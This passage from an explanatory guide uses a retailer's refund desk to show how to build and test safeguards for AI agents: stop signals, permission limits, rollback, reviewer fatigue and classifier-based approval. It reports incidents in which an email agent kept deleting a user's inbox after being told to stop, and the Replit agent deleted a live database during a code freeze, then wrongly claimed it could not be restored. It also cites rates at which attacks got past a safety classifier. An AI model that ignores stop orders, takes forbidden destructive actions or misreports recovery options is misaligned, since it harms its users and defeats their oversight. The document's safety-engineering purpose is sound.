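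Facts can change during a long pause. If a refund waits from Friday to Monday, a clerk may have paid the customer in the shop on Saturday. LangChain advises rereading outside information before acting, and the desk's software should check the ledger before it issues the refund. Updating the desk's software can also break a waiting run. Google's *Resume stopped agents*, a guide to its agent framework, warns that changing a stopped workflow before resuming it isn't supported. For approvals that take a long time, OpenAI suggests keeping the old version of its SDK alongside the new one.

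### How resuming can pay a customer twice

LangGraph divides a program into steps called nodes. When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from the beginning, so any code in that node before the pause runs again.

Suppose a customer returns a $150 grinder and a $90 kettle from the same order, and the developers have put both refunds in one node. The node pays $150 for the grinder, which needs no approval, and then pauses for Dana to approve the kettle refund because the total would exceed $200. When she approves it, the node restarts from the beginning, pays the $150 again, reads her decision, and pays $90. The customer receives $390 instead of $240. If Dana refuses the kettle refund, the node still restarts, so the customer receives $300 instead of $150.

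The developers can fix this by moving the approval ahead of both refunds, or by splitting the node so that the grinder's refund finishes before the pause. Setu complained in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, that such splitting "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". The claim numbers described earlier would also prevent the second payment if the payment service checks them.

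Google's framework has a similar problem after a crash. It restores the results of tools that finished and reruns the one that didn't, so a tool may run more than once. Google gives purchases as an example of where this does damage. If the server loses power after the payment service has sent $240 but before the framework has saved the result, the framework will send the request again.

OpenAI's SDK continues from the interrupted point after an approval, which avoids the grinder problem. If it crashed during a payment, it would still be unclear whether the payment went through, as after any timeout.

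The developers can extend their earlier tests of repeated payments by pausing and resuming the desk before and after every action that changes something. The system passes if it issues exactly one refund for each approved claim and none for a rejected one. The grinder fault would show up the first time, because the node restarts on every resume.

### Stopping every agent

Suppose that after an outage the orchestrator starts four payments agents to clear the backlog of 833 refunds. The shift manager notices duplicate refunds and stops the orchestrator. But the payments agents keep paying, because they are separate programs with their own access to the payment service, and each has about 200 refunds in its queue.

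The stop signal therefore has to reach every agent that the orchestrator started, and any agents that those agents started. The trace's records of parent and child operations show which agents these are. An agent may still miss the signal because of a network fault, or the hosting software may restart it automatically. For this reason, the retailer should first withdraw the agents' credentials, so that the payment service refuses their requests, and then stop the programs and empty the queues. If a permit is valid for ten minutes, an agent that is still running can make payments for up to ten minutes unless the software checks at each payment whether the permit has been withdrawn. If clerks share the agents' login, withdrawing it locks out the clerks too.

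Even this may be too slow if a person has to start it. At ten refunds a second (an invented speed), all 833 refunds go out in 83 seconds. The hourly ceiling would stop the batch after 83 refunds, in about eight seconds, but only if it checks the total before each payment. A separate monitor that reads the ledger and takes five seconds to stop the agents would let another 50 refunds through, worth $3,000.

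### Testing the stop button

In the sandbox, testers send the stop signal 20 times at each of five stages: during an order lookup, while a refund waits for approval, after the payment service has received a request but before it replies, between the refund and the email, and halfway through a batch. The pass marks for the four measures below are invented.

| Measure | How to check it | Pass mark |
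|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the signal to the last action in any outside system | At most 5 seconds in every test |
| Actions completed after the signal | Later entries in the ledger, the mail server and the order database | None, except refunds the payment service had already accepted |
| Surviving agents | The servers' lists of running programs, and a test payment with each old credential | No agent running and every payment refused |
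| Accuracy of rollback | Comparison of all records with a copy from before the fault | Every wrong change undone and no other change lost |

The testers should report the longest time to halt. If the system takes one second to halt in 99 tests and a minute in another, the average is 1.6 seconds, but the system could issue 600 refunds in that minute.

Some faults appear only after the stop. A refund that was waiting for approval when the manager stopped the desk must not go out if Dana later clicks "approve". If the payment service received a refund request before the stop but had not replied, staff must check the ledger before restarting the run.

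Rollback can also destroy good data. Suppose a faulty agent changes 400 order records in an hour, and staff restore the database from a copy made before that hour. This corrects all 400 records but erases 12 address changes that customers made in the meantime. A test that checked only the 400 records would score the rollback at 100 per cent.

The manager should run some of these tests herself, without help from the developers and from wherever she would be on a Sunday night.

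### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had an AI agent called OpenClaw connected to her email. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the conversation to fit the model's context, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction.

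The agent began deleting its user's emails. A screenshot shows her asking at 6.00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01 and told it to stop twice more by 6.03, but the agent kept running commands to clear her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Yue's explanation may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she says she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and hadn't worked out what she might have missed. Yue doesn't say how many emails she lost in the posts that Willison and Windows Central quote, and AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes the case as an attempt to delete them.

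A permission limit would have been the most useful safeguard. The agent only needed to read emails to make suggestions, so a login that couldn't delete anything would have prevented the damage even with nobody watching. Yue's approval rule existed only as text in the conversation, where compaction could remove it. Her orders to stop also went into the conversation, and she had no way to stop the software directly from her phone.

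The retailer can test for the same faults. A tester makes a conversation long enough to trigger compaction, then has the payments agent request a $240 refund and checks that the agent still waits for approval. The shift manager also uses her own phone to try to stop the desk while the agents are busy.

### The Replit database

Replit is a service whose AI agent builds and runs software from a user's instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts and the agent's replies. The agent wrote that it had run a database command without asking, although its instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". By its own count, it had deleted the records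 of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that Replit was wrong and the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already said a rollback included database changes. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent didn't have access to the proper internal documents.

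The main gap was again in the permissions, which let an agent working on new code change the live database. The freeze did not prevent this because it was only an instruction. Lemkin wrote on 20 July that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such tools, and that the agent had just broken it again.

Replit began separating the development database from the live one within days. It now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, so changes there don't directly alter live data. Masad also promised a planning mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking the database.

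In this case there was a way to undo what the agent did, but the person who needed it asked the agent whether it would work. A retailer should therefore keep written recovery instructions outside the desk, and every few months have staff use them to restore a test database without asking an agent for help.

### Reversal and compensation

A true reversal restores the earlier state. If the desk wrongly marks an order as refunded, a clerk can change the status back, and the error does no harm if nobody has relied on it. Compensation is a new action that makes up for an effect staff can't undo, such as honouring a refund that an email wrongly promised.

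Refunds can fall into either group. Staff may be able to cancel one that the payment service hasn't sent yet. Once the money has arrived, they have to ask for it back, and some customers will refuse. The retailer should report cancelled, returned and lost refunds separately. Suppose staff practise on 20 wrong refunds, with testers playing the customers, and they cancel 12, get five back by asking and lose three. If the retailer reported only a "recovery rate" of 85 per cent, readers wouldn't know that five of the recovered refunds had already reached customers, who had to be asked to return them.

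Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 per cent of 998,481 tool calls made through its public service appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call from that call alone, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version. In a usual run, the refund desk makes four tool calls and one of them sends an email, so a quarter of its actions are irreversible.

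For each action that staff can't reverse, the retailer should write a compensating action before release and name who may authorise it. Code should take the amount for any correction from the ledger, because a wrong amount would make things worse.

### How much can a reviewer read?

At three minutes each, the desk's 120 daily approvals take six hours. Reviewing all 1,000 requests would take 50 hours. Even with only 120 to review, one person may fall behind when many arrive together. If 40 arrive between noon and one o'clock, they will take two hours to review.

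A reviewer who falls behind can catch up by spending less time on each refund. At 20 seconds each, she would finish all 120 in 40 minutes, and the log would show the same 120 approvals as if she had taken longer. IMDA therefore recommends monitoring how long reviewers take and how often they override the agent. These figures can be a warning sign, but they don't show whether the reviewers refused the right refunds.

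The retailer can test its reviewers by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue. Over ten working days, it mixes 20 of them into about 1,200 real approval requests. Some refund the wrong order, some ignore store credit, and some pay more than the policy allows. The software must block these payments even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded errors, but not which items they are.

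If the reviewers catch 14 of the 20 seeded errors, the rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 48 to 86 per cent. If they catch 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60 to 78 per cent. With only 20 errors, a retailer that wanted to show a rate of at least 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would need the reviewers to catch all of them.

The six misses may share a cause, such as a fact missing from the reviewers' screen. If so, the retailer should fix that before it retrains anyone. It should also count how many correct refunds the reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused every refund would catch all 20 errors.

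### What happens when people approve all day

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them enough. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures relevant to both. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, which can ask a user for permission before it runs a command.

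Users approve 97 per cent of Claude's requests to run a command, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement. Still, a user can change the whole job when she reviews a plan, and a single command gives her little to think about.

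Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

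The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. The decline may also have a cause other than fatigue, since testers who click quickly may reach 50 requests more often and may have been less careful from the start. The retailer can tell these explanations apart by planting errors in the requests that the same reviewers see in the morning and in the afternoon. If they catch far fewer in the afternoon, two people should share the 120 approvals.

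The retailer can look for automation bias in a similar way. For half of the seeded errors, reviewers write down the amount they think the customer is owed before they see the agent's figure. If they catch more of these errors than the others, the retailer should redesign the screen.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In its study of autonomy, new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from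 approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but users interrupted only partly for safety reasons. In 32 per cent of cases they did so to supply missing context or corrections, and in 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A programmer watching one agent on her screen can also interrupt far more easily than a manager responsible for 1,000 refund requests a day.

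### A person or a rule?

Anthropic gave the same 1,053 dangerous commands to its automatic classifier, which judges whether each action is harmful. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0 per cent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that the classifier had let through, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6 per cent).

Anthropic was about to make this classifier the default in its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable. Among flagged sessions from real use, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose which mode to use, and people with risky tasks may have chosen differently from the rest.

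Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands got past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested the classifier with attacks designed to defeat it. The classifier missed 12 per cent of these, then 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

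A fixed rule, such as the price check, is better than either when someone can write one. The retailer could divide the work as follows.

| Action | Automatic control | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Access only to the fields the agents need | None before the action |
| Refund up to $200 in total on an order | Price check, claim number and hourly ceiling | Audit a random 50 decisions a day |
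| Refund above $200 | The same checks | Approve each one |
| Send an email | Code fills in the amount after the refund succeeds, and a ten-minute delay | Delete wrong emails during the delay |
| Raise a limit or lift the ceiling | No agent has permission | Two people agree |

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Taken literally, this would require someone to approve all 1,000 emails a day, which would take almost 17 hours at one minute each. A fixed template removes most of the risk with much less work, and reviewers can concentrate on the few emails that need free text.

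A reviewer on the large refunds can still catch errors that a price check would miss, such as store credit that appears only in the customer's message. The approvals are worth their cost only if she reads the messages carefully enough. Suppose she earns $25 an hour, and 1 per cent of the 120 large refunds are wrong, at an average loss of $300 (invented figures). Those errors would cost $360 a day. If she caught 70 per cent of them, she would prevent about $250 of losses for $150 in wages. Reviewing the other 880 requests would take 44 hours and cost $1,100, but would prevent only $420 of losses by catching seven of the ten wrong $60 refunds.

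Her work on the large refunds pays for itself if she catches at least 42 per cent of the errors. She caught 14 of the 20, and even the low end of the interval is 48 per cent, which is enough to justify her job. If she caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, she would save $49 a day, less than her work costs. The retailer would then have to improve her screen or shorten her queue before it could count her approval as a safeguard.
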